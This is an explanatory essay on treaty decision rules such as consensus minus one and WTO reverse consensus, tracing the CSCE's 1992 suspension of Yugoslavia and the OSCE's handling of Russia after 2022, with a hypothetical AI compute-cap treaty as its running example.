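# Consensus minus one and reverse consensus: treaty findings the accused state cannot block

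## Who can block a decision under unanimity, consensus minus one and reverse consensus?

Consensus minus one and reverse consensus are decision rules that let an international body find that a member state has broken an agreement even if that state objects. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a Cold War forum that later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), adopted consensus minus one in 1992. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used reverse consensus in trade disputes since 1995. Both rules are relevant to whether an agreement to limit advanced AI could produce findings against a state that develops it.

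In a hypothetical treaty, ten states agree to cap the computing power that any developer on their territory may use to train an AI system. They set up a council, with one seat each, to hear complaints. One member accuses another of allowing a training run above the cap. The council must decide whether the accused state broke the agreement, and the accused state has the same rights on the council as every other member. If the decision must be unanimous, the accused state can block a finding against it by objecting.

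### What each rule requires

Under unanimity, a decision passes only if every state entitled to vote votes for it, so a state can defeat a proposal by voting against it, abstaining or not attending. Consensus is looser, because a decision passes if no state formally objects, and silence counts as acceptance. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) points out that a state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text. In July 2025 the United States "disassociated" itself from four paragraphs of a UN working group's report on digital security but let the report pass. An accused state could also disassociate itself from a finding against it and let the finding pass, but it has little reason to.

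The OSCE and the WTO define consensus in nearly the same way. The *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) define it as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State", and a state that misses the meeting does not count as objecting. Under a footnote to Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, consensus exists if no member present at the meeting formally objects to the proposed decision.

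According to InforMEA, an online reference on environmental treaties, the presiding officer judges whether there is consensus, relying on a subjective sense of the meeting. The officer has less discretion once a state objects openly. At the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected, and delegates argued over whether overwhelming support could still amount to consensus. The president ruled that it could not. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could decide by vote, and it passed by 154 to 3.

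Under consensus minus one, any state can block a decision except the state concerned. The CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992) established the rule, which allows action without that state's consent in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. The CSCE has used it once, to suspend Yugoslavia. The OSCE also has a "consensus minus two" rule, under which ministers can send two states in a dispute to conciliation even if both object. It has never used this rule, which would not produce a finding against either state.

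In a WTO dispute, a panel (a small group of independent experts) writes a report on whether the accused state broke the rules. Under reverse consensus, the Dispute Settlement Body, the meeting of all WTO members, adopts the report unless it decides by consensus *not* to. The ordinary definition of consensus applies to that negative decision, so a single member who is present can secure adoption by objecting to the report's rejection. A complainant that has won will normally do this. If the panel cleared the accused state, that state could secure adoption in the same way.

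| Rule | When a decision passes | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every state entitled to vote votes for it | Any one state, including the accused |
| Consensus | No state formally objects | Any one state, including the accused |
| Consensus minus one | No state other than the accused formally objects | Any one state other than the accused |
| Reverse consensus | Always, unless every state present agrees to reject it | All states present together, including the complainant |

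Under a reversed default, a measure takes effect unless a stated number of states votes to stop it. Reverse consensus is the strongest form of this rule. The number of states needed to block a measure matters more than whether it passes by default. Under the OSCE's "silence procedure", for example, the chair sets a deadline and a decision passes if nobody objects by then, but a single written objection can block it, even if it comes from the accused state.

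Any of the WTO's 166 members can block an ordinary decision, and states have reasons to keep this veto even when they expect others to misuse it. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, criticises abuse of the veto but defends consensus because it gives small states an equal voice and because outvoted states are unlikely to comply with decisions that cut against their vital interests. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* supports the point about compliance with a formal model. Most voting models assume that somebody can enforce the result, but without that assumption, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, doubt that any existing system both allows efficient collective decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. South Centre's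 *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) describes proposals to attach consequences to a member that objects, while India and the African Group, among others, read consensus as an unqualified standard.

Much of this defence concerns new obligations, so it applies only partly to a finding of noncompliance, a formal decision that a state has broken an obligation it already has. The accused state consented when it joined. Schlager (2020), in *The Consensus Rule*, a brief for the US Helsinki Commission, reasons this way about a procedure that in some circumstances lets a small group of OSCE states send a mission to another state. Schlager treats the host's consent to the mission as part of its earlier consent to the procedure. This seems to answer the complaint about sovereignty, but it does not solve the compliance problem, since a state that could not block the finding can still ignore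 it.

### The odds that nobody objects

Consensus minus one takes away the accused state's veto and leaves everyone else's in place. Suppose that *n* states sit on the council. The accused state's objection does not count, and the complainant will not object to its own complaint, so *n* − 2 states remain that might. If each of them objects with probability *p*, independently of the others, the finding passes with probability

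(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 2)

If *p* is 2%, an illustrative value rather than an estimate, the finding passes about 85% of the time in the ten-state council, which has eight possible objectors. With the OSCE's 57 states, there are 55 possible objectors and the finding passes about 33% of the time. In a body as large as the WTO, it would pass less than 4% of the time. To get back to 90% with 57 states, *p* would have to fall to about 0.2%, so that each government objected to roughly one finding in 500.

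Governments do not decide independently. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, call the assumption of independence "quite unrealistic" in the theory of elections, and their most extreme counterexample is an electorate in which everybody votes the same way. If 55 states all followed a single lead and objected together 2% of the time, the finding would pass 98% of the time, regardless of the number of states.

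Dependence between states' objections can also lower the odds that a finding passes. Suppose unhappy states take turns, so that only one objects to any given finding. Fifty states that each object to a different 2% of findings can block all of them. So in a 57-state body where each state has a 2% chance of objecting, the success rate could be anywhere from zero to 98%, and the 33% figure should carry very little weight. The small council is much less sensitive to how objections are distributed. Eight states at 2% each can block at most 16% of findings, so at least 84% pass whatever the pattern.

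There is some evidence that states share the work of blocking. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in disarmament talks governments can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, which makes opposition look more isolated than it is. In February 2024 India refused to join a consensus on adding an investment agreement negotiated by 126 members to the WTO's rulebook. Van den Bossche recounts that South Africa and Türkiye had joined the objection when the proposal came back at later meetings. The dispute was about new rules, not a state's guilt, but it suggests that winning over the one visible objector may not be enough.

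The formula's most misleading assumption is that every state has the same *p*. A correct version multiplies the (1 − *p*) terms for all the states, using each state's own probability of objecting. An ally that is certain to object has *p* = 1, which makes the whole product zero whatever the other states' positions. Schlager gives this as one reason the rule has seen so little use, because an accused country can often find at least one ally, and usually a few more. The ally may not even have to object in public, because the OSCE's chair sometimes shelves a decision when a state merely threatens to deny consensus.

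Allowing a few objections would make a finding harder to block than excluding only the accused state would. In 1994 the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly proposed "approximate consensus", under which decisions would pass with the agreement of 90% of the members and of the financial contributors. Ignoring the financial condition, 52 of today's 57 states would have to agree, so a finding could pass over the objections of the accused state, a firm ally and three others. If each of the other states had the same 2% chance of objecting, independently of the rest, a finding would pass more than 99% of the time.

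Under reverse consensus, a report is adopted unless every member agrees to reject it, so the complainant can secure adoption alone by objecting to rejection, as it is certain to do. The accused state's allies, any one of which could block a finding under consensus minus one, cannot prevent adoption, whatever the size of the body. To stop the report, the accused state would have to persuade the complainant and every other member not to object to rejection.

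Consensus minus one relies on states other than the accuser and the accused to judge an accusation, and very small bodies have few or none. With three members, the one remaining state is the only judge. With two, the exponent in the formula is zero, so the finding always passes and the accuser decides alone. Each side could then convict the other at the same meeting, so the rule would be worthless in an agreement between two rival powers. Reverse consensus also lets one state force adoption in a two-member body, but outsiders wrote the report and might have found against that state. If complainants could write their own reports, they could use reverse consensus to convict any state they accused, whatever the size of the body.

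### Facts, breach and consequences

A vote on whether a state "violated the agreement" often merges three decisions. In the imagined case, the council must first determine how much computing power the training run used. It must then decide whether that was a breach, which could be difficult if the developer trained two models, each below the cap, and then merged them, and the agreement does not make clear whether that counts as one run. If there was a breach, the members must choose a response, such as a public statement, an order to stop, the loss of a vote or trade measures.

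The WTO handles findings and retaliation in separate steps. A panel normally has three members, who serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments. Citizens of the disputing states cannot sit on it unless both sides agree. The panel makes an "objective assessment" of the facts and of whether the measure conforms to the rules, and its report must set out its findings of fact and reasoning. If it finds a breach, it recommends that the state bring the measure into line with the rules. Retaliation comes later, and only if the state has failed to comply within a reasonable period.

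Under the CSCE's rule, one political body, either the ministers or their senior officials, both judges whether the violations are clear, gross and uncorrected and chooses the response. The 1992 text provides for no panel and no separate vote on the facts. It limits the response to political declarations and other political steps outside the territory of the state concerned.

Deciding the finding and the sanction in a single vote makes the finding easier to block. A government may accept that the breach happened but oppose the sanction, perhaps because its own trade would suffer, and its objection then defeats both. Suppose that in the ten-state council each uninvolved state has a 2% chance of objecting to the finding and a further 5% chance of objecting to the sanction. The chance of adopting the finding falls from 85% in a separate vote to about 56% in a combined one. If the council voted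 on the finding first, the chance of adopting it would stay at 85%, and the finding would stand even if members then failed to agree on sanctions.

Removing the veto at one step may leave it intact at another. The WTO's reverse consensus rule covers the adoption of a report, but a panel can write a useful report only if it can establish the facts. Panels have the right to seek information from any source, and a member "should respond promptly and fully" when asked, which is weaker than an order. This weakness may matter less in a tariff dispute, because many trade measures are published laws. The records of a training run, however, are kept in a data centre, and a state could hold up a finding without casting a vote by refusing to hand them over or to admit inspectors.

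## How was consensus minus one written and used against Yugoslavia in 1992?

Until about 1990 the CSCE took few decisions that an accused state would have wanted to block. It had no permanent institutions, and according to *The Consensus Rule*, governments used consensus mostly to adopt commitments on good behaviour and to set the date and place of their next meeting. The commitments were political promises rather than treaty law. Consensus gave them much of their force, because a government that had agreed to every word could hardly claim later that others had imposed them.

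In November 1990 the CSCE's leaders set up a Council of foreign ministers and a Committee of Senior Officials to prepare the Council's meetings and carry out its decisions. When fighting broke out in Yugoslavia in June 1991, the new bodies had to respond to a war in which one of the parties could veto their decisions. Augustín (2023), in *The Helsinki Process during the CSCE Chairmanship*, drew on the CSCE's archives in Prague and an interview with a Czechoslovak delegate. He writes that the Yugoslav delegation had long blocked documents on the Balkans in the senior officials' committee, and that this led ministers to agree on a way around its veto.

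Václav Havel, the president of Czechoslovakia, which took over the CSCE chair in January 1992, was among the leaders who wanted much more. He proposed making CSCE commitments legally binding, with sanctions for breaking them, and creating an executive body like the UN Security Council. The ministers settled for a narrow exception to consensus. They adopted it by consensus, so Yugoslavia, which still had its full rights in January, cannot have blocked it.

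### What paragraph 16 allows

Paragraph 16 of the Prague Document, which the CSCE adopted with immediate effect at its meeting of 30 and 31 January 1992, sets out the consensus-minus-one exception. It lets the CSCE take "appropriate action" without the agreement of the state concerned in response to "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of relevant CSCE commitments.

The "State concerned" is the state whose violations are at issue. Any uninvolved state can still block CSCE action by itself, so Perry (1998), in *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, is too broad in describing the rule to mean that one participating state cannot. The rule would also do little against two states that broke their commitments together, since each could object to action against the other.

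The test is demanding because a violation must be "clear, gross and uncorrected" all at once. The document does not define these words. On an ordinary reading, "clear" is about proof, "gross" is about scale, and "uncorrected" means that the state had a chance to put things right and didn't. A government that announces a troop withdrawal can therefore argue that it is correcting the violation, whether or not the troops move. In the imagined AI treaty, a training run 5% over the cap might be a clear violation but not a gross one.

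Governments themselves judge whether a violation meets this test, and no panel establishes the facts. The ministers in Prague did have a report from a CSCE human rights mission that had visited Yugoslavia, and they cited its conclusions when they decided to keep the situation there under review. Paragraph 16 leaves such missions in place but does not require their findings before governments act. Governments could rely on a mission's report, newspapers or their own intelligence, and they did not have to give reasons.

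The rule covers less than the phrase "CSCE commitments" suggests. The paragraph is under a heading about safeguarding human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and opens by stating that purpose. The CSCE also had commitments on military openness, such as giving notice of large exercises. The rule probably would not have applied to a state that hid an exercise, though the word "relevant" leaves some room for argument.

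Either the ministers or the senior officials may act. Every participating state sat in both bodies, but the Prague Document required the officials to meet at least every three months and made them the ministers' agent between Council meetings. The officials took the main decisions against Yugoslavia.

Finally, the response must be political and must take effect outside the accused state's territory. The other states may condemn the accused state or refuse to sit with it, but they may not use the rule to send in observers, inspectors or peacekeepers. A trade embargo would be hard to describe as a political step. The ministers asked a long follow-up meeting in Helsinki, due to open in March, to work out in more detail how to apply the rule. The officials used the rule before that meeting had finished.

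### From losing a veto to losing a seat

By the spring of 1992 the war had spread to Bosnia and Herzegovina, which the European Community recognised as independent on 6 April. In Helsinki, Austria and Hungary circulated a memorandum on 10 April, Yugoslavia circulated its own on 12 April, and the participating states adopted a statement on 15 April (Weller 1992, *The International Response to the Dissolution of the Socialist Federal Republic*). By the end of the month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serbian Sanctions*, the conference was due to discuss calls for a trade embargo on Serbia and for Serbia to be expelled from the International Monetary Fund. At least 200 people had died and 200,000 had fled their homes. Serbia denied any part in the fighting.

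At an emergency meeting on 12 May, the senior officials adopted a much milder measure. Their declaration condemned those responsible for the violence in Bosnia and criticised Belgrade's lack of resolve in seeking to end it. Citing clear, gross and uncorrected violations, they decided that until 30 June the CSCE would act on the crisis without Yugoslavia's consent. Yugoslavia kept its seat and its veto over everything else. According to Simic's *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, the officials passed a further declaration in the same way on 20 May.

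On 8 July they went further and shut Yugoslavia out of the CSCE altogether. No Yugoslav representative could attend the Helsinki summit, which opened the next day, or any other meeting until 14 October, when the officials would review the decision. The participating states give the date as 8 July in a note in a 1994 agreement on military openness, which IFSH (1997) reprints. Perry dates the exclusion to 10 July, but a decision taken then could not have kept Yugoslavia out of a summit that began on the 9th. On 10 July the leaders confirmed the suspension, which the OSCE's *Helsinki Summit* also mentions.

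Sources also disagree about when the CSCE first used the rule. The OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* describes the July suspension as the only time it was used. Augustín identifies the May declaration as the first use, and he must be right, since Yugoslavia cited paragraph 16 when it protested against the declaration. The May declaration and the July suspension are best counted as two stages of one case.

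Simic puts the first use even earlier, claiming that the CSCE relied on consensus minus one to admit Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia without Yugoslavia's agreement. This does not seem to fit the text of paragraph 16, because admitting a new member is not a response to a gross violation. If the other states did override Yugoslavia, they were borrowing the idea rather than applying the paragraph. They may not have needed to override it in Bosnia's case, because Belgrade said in a letter circulated by the United Nations that it had promised not to obstruct the breakaway republics' participation in international legal institutions.

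The officials upheld the exclusion in September, November and December 1992 and again in August 1993. The December decision kept the suspension in force and provided for review "as appropriate", with no date. While the exclusion had an end date, states friendly to Belgrade could in principle have let it lapse by refusing to renew it. Once it was open-ended, the members had to agree before Yugoslavia could return, so any one of them could keep it out. According to Simic, Yugoslav politicians expected that any full member could easily block a return, and that Albania and the other former Yugoslav republics might well want to.

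### Why no other state objected

Any of about fifty other states could have blocked these seven decisions, made between May 1992 and August 1993. Some were sympathetic to Belgrade, but none did. If each state had an independent 2% chance of objecting to each decision, the illustrative figure used earlier, all seven would pass less than once in a thousand times. The most likely explanation is that diplomats put a text forward only once they knew nobody would block it.

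Yugoslavia's own account supports this. The day after the May declaration, its chargé d'affaires at the UN, Djoric (1992), forwarded a foreign ministry statement in *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*. The statement called the outcome a compromise, reached after several days of "long and arduous negotiations" over Yugoslavia's future status and continued membership. The ministry thanked unnamed states for resisting a harsher result. The members compromised again in July. The Christian Science Monitor's *CSCE Stalls Over Use of Force in Yugoslavia* reported that the United States and Germany wanted Belgrade kept out until it lived up to CSCE principles, and that the members agreed it would be kept out for three months.

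The vetoes the other states still held probably affected the result, even though nobody used one. States that disliked the harsher proposals could insist on a narrow subject and an early expiry date in return for not objecting.

Russia was the most important of Belgrade's traditional friends, but its reasons must be inferred. The official record is little help because, as Perry points out, the organisation publishes its major statements as consensus texts, which hide what each state wanted.

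The general direction of Russian policy is probably a large part of why Russia did not cast a lone veto on behalf of Belgrade. Russia in Global Affairs describes President Boris Yeltsin and his foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, as broadly continuing Mikhail Gorbachev's course and trying to bring Russia back into the international mainstream. A veto would have worked against that effort. In the same months, however, according to Augustín, Russia worried that CSCE peacekeeping would become a way to meddle in members' internal affairs. Consensus minus one may have been easier for it to accept because the rule allowed only steps outside the territory of the state concerned.

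By July the exclusion also added little to the measures Yugoslavia already faced. The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions at the end of May, and Russia, which could have vetoed them, had not. This cannot explain the May declaration, which preceded the sanctions, but it fits the low expectations that other governments had of the CSCE. At the Helsinki summit, Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, told reporters that he did not think anyone expected the CSCE "to be operative on Yugoslavia" (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Joint Press Conference with Douglas Hurd in Helsinki*, 1992). He said the real work lay with the European Community and the UN.

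Russia did not block the May 1992 declaration, but its position later changed. The Moscow Times' *CSCE Debacle Leaves Russia Isolated* reported that Russia refused to condemn the violence in Bosnia at the CSCE's Budapest summit in 1994. The rule's wording was still the same, but the declaration would probably have failed if it had first come up in Budapest.

At the Helsinki summit, other states' vetoes could still delay action even without Yugoslavia present. Leaders wanted a declaration on the Yugoslav war. Hurd explained that some delegations had linked it to a separate declaration on Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory over which Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting, and that disagreement over the Nagorno-Karabakh text was blocking the Yugoslav one. Leaders adopted the Yugoslav declaration in the summit's closing minutes. The Christian Science Monitor noted that it was weaker than recent statements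 by the European Community and the G7 group of industrial countries, and that it left out any support for using military means to protect aid deliveries. Even after the January reform, Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, named the CSCE's size and consensus rule as its two main problems.

### Punished for its conduct, or for its name?

In May, Yugoslavia objected that the CSCE was turning from a forum for dialogue into one for "accusations and punishment". It argued that the members were violating consensus, the principle that had set the CSCE apart from other institutions. The foreign ministry found it especially painful that this had happened in Helsinki, where the participating states had chosen Belgrade in 1975 to host their first follow-up meeting. It called the declaration unfair and said that Yugoslavia could neither accept it nor prevent its adoption.

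Yugoslavia rejected the finding but conceded that the procedure allowed it, which is about as much as the drafters of paragraph 16 could have hoped for. The statement that Djoric passed on acknowledged that the other states had complied strictly with the Prague Document.

The July exclusion was easier to attack because, as Simic points out, none of the organisation's documents provided for suspending a member. He reports that critics, including the Yugoslav government and some European diplomats and security experts, called the decision legally and politically unfounded. Defenders can reply that keeping a delegation out of a conference room in Helsinki is a political step outside Yugoslavia's territory, which paragraph 16 permits. That seems the better reading of the words, but if the ministers had meant to create a power to exclude a member, they would probably have said so.

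It is also unclear whether Yugoslavia lost its seat for its conduct or because of the dispute over who succeeded the old federation. On 27 April 1992, two weeks before the first declaration, Serbia and Montenegro had proclaimed a new Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and claimed the old federation's place in international bodies. Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Macedonia had to apply to the CSCE as new states, and they saw no reason why Serbia and Montenegro should keep the old seat automatically. On 7 July, the day before the exclusion, the G7 leaders issued a communiqué, reproduced in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Munich Economic Summit* (1992). It rejected Serbia and Montenegro's claim to be the sole successor and, in the next sentence, called for Yugoslavia's suspension from the CSCE.

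The CSCE never fully separated the two issues. Its documents began to refer to "Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro)" in July 1992, but the old nameplate stayed in use at meetings. Albania stated for the record that using the new name did not mean recognising a successor.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Yugoslavia was suspended mainly for its conduct. The May declaration was about violence in Bosnia, and the G7 leaders said that all sides had contributed to the war but that the Serbian leadership and the army it controlled bore the greatest share of the blame. On 30 June the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE (1992), condemned Belgrade for shelling Dubrovnik and other Croatian cities and for supporting Serbian irregulars. The terms of the suspension also support this reading, since Perry reports that Yugoslavia still had to honour its CSCE commitments and pay its dues,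 which would make no sense for a state that had never been a member.

The dispute over succession gave some governments a second reason to want Belgrade out, and it made it less clear what Belgrade had to do to return. Paragraph 16 did not require anyone to state which ground they relied on, whereas a panel required to give written reasons would have had to do so.

### The observers in Kosovo and the argument over readmission

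While suspended, the Yugoslav delegation could not attend meetings or join debates, but it continued to receive documents and could circulate its own. Yugoslavia stopped paying its dues after 1994, and by August 1998 it owed about 13.3 million Austrian schillings.

The most concrete harm from the suspension was to the CSCE's work inside Yugoslavia. In September 1992 the CSCE sent long-term observer missions to Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, regions with large minorities, to discourage violence and promote respect for human rights. Belgrade signed a memorandum on the missions' work on 28 October, more than three months after its exclusion, and agreed to extend their mandate once. In 1993, with the suspension still in force, it refused a second extension and the observers had to leave. The other states could not use paragraph 16 to keep them there, because it did not authorize action inside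 Yugoslavia's territory.

Simic attributes the end of the missions to the suspension. Belgrade might have tired of foreign observers in Kosovo anyway, so it is hard to say how much the CSCE's decision contributed. The suspension at least gave Belgrade a reason to cite for ending the missions and something to ask for in exchange for allowing them.

The two sides then argued for years about who should move first. In the summer of 1993 Sweden, which held the CSCE's chair, told Belgrade that letting the missions resume was the basic condition for its return. In talks in July and August 1998, Perry writes, the OSCE still insisted on this, while Belgrade said it would admit the missions once it was a full member again, as other host states were. Belgrade suggested doing both at the same time. The OSCE refused, and also required Belgrade to apply for membership in the normal way and to accept a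 mission by Felipe González, the chair's personal representative, which had not been among the original terms.

By then fighting in Kosovo had made the question more urgent, and OSCE members disagreed about what to do. Supporters of continued exclusion argued that Belgrade was still violating the commitments that had led to its suspension. They said that readmitting it without any change in behaviour would suggest to other members that those commitments were optional, and would restore Belgrade's veto. Russia was prominent among the supporters of engagement, who answered that criticizing Belgrade in its absence was unlikely to influence anyone. There was also a case for not reopening the question, because a formal debate could end without consensus and show Belgrade that the members were divided.

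Perry concluded that six years of suspension had achieved little beyond, possibly, the moral high ground, and that Belgrade's behaviour had not changed significantly. The second point seems right, and exclusion was not enough to change Belgrade's conduct. But it is a less reliable measure of the suspension's effect, because UN sanctions, two wars and much other diplomacy were at work in the same years, and nobody can know how Belgrade would have behaved with a seat.

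Perry proposed letting Yugoslavia apply as a new state, giving it full rights, and using consensus minus one only if it obstructed action on its own region. This would essentially restore the arrangement of May 1992, which had removed Yugoslavia's veto over such action but kept its diplomats in the room to hear the criticism. The worry that readmission would let Belgrade block everything is therefore weaker than it seems, provided that no other state objected to using the rule again. That condition was hard to count on by 1998, when Russia openly supported reinstatement.

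In October 1998 Yugoslavia, still suspended from the OSCE, agreed to let 2,000 of the organisation's unarmed verifiers into Kosovo. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, negotiated the deal with the American envoy Richard Holbrooke, and it left Yugoslavia's status in the OSCE unresolved.

The suspension ended only after Milošević fell from power in October 2000, and the OSCE dates Yugoslavia's return to 7 November. At the end of that month, Yugoslavia's new president signed the organisation's founding documents at a ministerial meeting in Vienna, as the leaders of the former Soviet republics had agreed to do when they joined in 1992. In 2001 the OSCE opened a new mission in the country and formally dissolved the ones that Belgrade had shut out in 1993.

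## Why has consensus minus one not been used again?

Paragraph 16 of the Prague Document stayed in force after Yugoslavia returned in November 2000, but the OSCE has never applied it to another state. It had occasion to when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and when the authorities in Belarus beat and jailed thousands of protesters after the 2020 presidential election. The clearest occasion was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another participating state, which began on 24 February 2022.

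### Ukraine asks for Russia's suspension

On 28 June 2022 Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called for Russia's suspension at the OSCE's annual security conference. He argued that Russia had violated all ten principles of the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 agreement on which the OSCE is based, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein reported in *Ukraine calls for suspending Russia from the OSCE* (2022). Kuleba also pointed out that the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, had expelled Russia in March.

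Russia's violations were easier to prove than Yugoslavia's. Yugoslavia had denied any part in the fighting in Bosnia, whereas Russia announced its invasion on television. There was also already a great deal of evidence of attacks on civilians, which paragraph 16 covers, even if Russia could have argued that the invasion itself was a matter of borders and not of human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to Liechtenstein, experts thought that Russia's conduct would certainly justify suspension, but they expected a proposal to fail. Belarus would probably oppose it, as might Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, the other members of a Russian-led military alliance.

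A UN vote gives some idea of who would have objected. On 7 April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all OSCE states, voted against, and Armenia did not vote. The vote is an imperfect guide, because joining a losing minority is much easier for a government than casting a conspicuous lone veto. Some of the Central Asian states might not have objected in Vienna, but Belarus almost certainly would have, since it had let Russian troops advance on Kyiv from its territory. Its objection alone would have blocked the decision. Accusing Belarus as well would not have helped, because Russia could have vetoed the finding against Belarus.

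Both bodies that did act against Russia could outvote its supporters. The Council of Europe's ministers can expel a member by a two-thirds majority, and the General Assembly needed two-thirds of the states voting for or against to vote in favour.

Kuleba replied that if the OSCE had no suitable procedure, it should create one. But creating one would require consensus, and diplomats in Vienna expected Russia and its allies to veto it. Yugoslavia had let paragraph 16 pass in January 1992 and lost its seat within six months, so a state that expects to be accused has good reason to object early.

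The likely veto is only part of the explanation, because many Western governments did not want to expel Russia either. Several of their diplomats told Liechtenstein that the idea had little support. Most states apparently still preferred to keep a platform for dialogue with Russia, even if that meant shrinking the organisation considerably. It is hard to know how firm this preference was, since a government that expects a proposal to fail has little reason to back it in public.

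### Defending the rules or keeping the forum

The argument for suspension is much the same as the argument for keeping Belgrade out in 1998. If a state can invade its neighbour and keep its full rights, other members may treat the founding principles as optional.

Suspension would also have taken away Russia's veto, which it was using often. By the end of June 2022 it had refused to extend either of the OSCE's field operations in Ukraine, a large monitoring mission and a smaller project office. It was also blocking the annual budget, so the OSCE could spend only a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month and could not start new projects. A diplomat told Liechtenstein that Ukraine's main aim was to start a discussion about a new mechanism to stop any single state from holding the organisation hostage in future.

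Opponents answered that the OSCE is one of the few places where Russia sits with Ukraine and Western governments. The political scientist P. Terrence Hopmann argued that expelling Russia would prevent the organisation from helping to negotiate an end to the war or carry out an eventual agreement. Arie Bloed, a long-time observer of the OSCE, predicted that a move to suspend Russia would lead it to withdraw completely. The Council of Europe's experience supports his prediction. The day before Russia was due to be expelled from the Council, it announced that it would leave. If Russia's allies had followed it out, the OSCE could also have lost its field offices in Central Asia.

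The events of 2014 are good evidence for keeping Russia in the OSCE. A few days after annexing Crimea, Russia joined a consensus to send civilian monitors to Ukraine. They stayed for eight years and reported on fighting on both sides of the front line in the east, where they needed the cooperation of forces that Russia backed. Yugoslavia shut out the observers in Kosovo while it was suspended, and a suspended Russia would probably not have helped to arrange the Ukraine mission either.

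Keeping Russia in the OSCE has achieved much less since March 2022, when Russia ended the monitoring mission. Hopmann's argument depends largely on a future settlement that needs OSCE monitors, and none had been reached by December 2026. The argument may still turn out to be right, but keeping Russia in has meant several years of blocked decisions.

Other members have found ways to act without Russia's agreement. When Russia blocked the OSCE's yearly human rights meeting, Poland, which held the chair in 2022, organised a conference in Warsaw under its own authority. Donor governments paid for a new programme in Ukraine outside the regular budget. Poland also refused to let Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, into the country for that year's ministerial meeting, though other Russian diplomats attended. These measures kept some of the OSCE's work going, but none could produce an OSCE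 finding that Russia had broken its commitments.

### The dispute over the next chair

The OSCE's members also need consensus to choose the country that chairs the organisation each year. Russia refused to accept Estonia for 2024, and the members settled on Malta only a month before the term began. At the end of 2026 they had similar difficulty agreeing on a chair for 2027.

Switzerland, the OSCE chair for 2026, proposed choosing the next three chairs together. Switzerland said a large majority of participating states supported the plan (Agence France-Presse, *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence*, Noovo Info, 2026). But ministers left their meeting in Lugano on 4 December without an agreement. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, told them that "a majority is not yet a consensus".

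Six countries had offered to chair the OSCE: Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway. According to PAN.am's *Armenia, Azerbaijan and four other countries seek OSCE chairmanship*, which draws on the European politics outlet Rapporteur, EU countries opposed Georgia because of its retreat from democracy and supported Cyprus, which Türkiye opposed. Azerbaijan looked like a possible compromise, but if EU governments had accepted it, they would have had to explain why they had ruled out Georgia over the same complaint. Talks had turned to Norway for 2027, though Moscow had not yet backed it. Norway's foreign minister said his country would serve in 2027 or 2028 as part of a wider agreement, according to Teige (2026), in *Norway Is in the Running to Lead the OSCE*.

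The outcome was still open on 6 December, with consultations due to resume in Vienna the following week (Ziegler, 2026, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*). If the members do not agree by 31 December, the OSCE will have no chair for the first time in its history. Alexandre Fasel, the senior Swiss official at the talks, warned that there would then be no Permanent Council, where ambassadors take the organisation's regular decisions, and no decisions at all. Paragraph 16 would then be of little use, because somebody has to convene the states before they can decide anything, with or without the accused state.

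States other than Russia also find the veto useful. EU governments used it, or threatened to, against Georgia, and Türkiye did the same against Cyprus. Governments that rely on consensus to stop candidates they dislike have reason to be careful about weakening it. Consensus has also not failed entirely, since the members adopted budgets for 2026 and 2027.

In late November Russia's envoy to the OSCE, Dmitry Polyansky, said that taking part would lose all meaning if the organisation finally abandoned consensus and began to deny the Russian delegation its vote. He added that things had not reached that point (Lenta.ru, *Российский дипломат назвал главное условие работы Москвы в ОБСЕ*, 2026). At Lugano a Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said that the organisation would eventually die unless the West changed course (Liu, *欧安组织轮值主席国难产 各方分歧难解*, 2026).

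Polyansky had an obvious interest in making suspension look harmful, and he also claimed that Western states still valued the chance to sit at the same table as Russia. But his threat is credible, given how Russia left the Council of Europe. His appeal to principle is weaker, because consensus minus one has been part of the OSCE's rules since 1992, when Russia accepted it. Using it against Russia would apply those rules rather than abandon them.

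### Excluding two states, or tolerating a few objections

The "consensus minus two" rule goes further than paragraph 16 by excluding two states from a decision instead of one. CSCE ministers adopted it in Stockholm in December 1992, soon after Yugoslavia's suspension, for disputes that two states cannot settle within a reasonable time. Both states can join the discussion about sending them to conciliation, but not the decision. A commission then hears both sides and proposes terms, which neither has to accept.

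Nobody has used the rule, probably because every uninvolved government has to go along with sending the two states to conciliation, and either state can then reject the resulting proposal. Two states that want conciliation can also arrange it themselves.

The rule would also have suited Russia and Ukraine poorly. It treats the two governments as parties to a dispute, and Ukraine, as the victim of an invasion, would have had good reason to resist that description. Belarus could have blocked the decision in any case.

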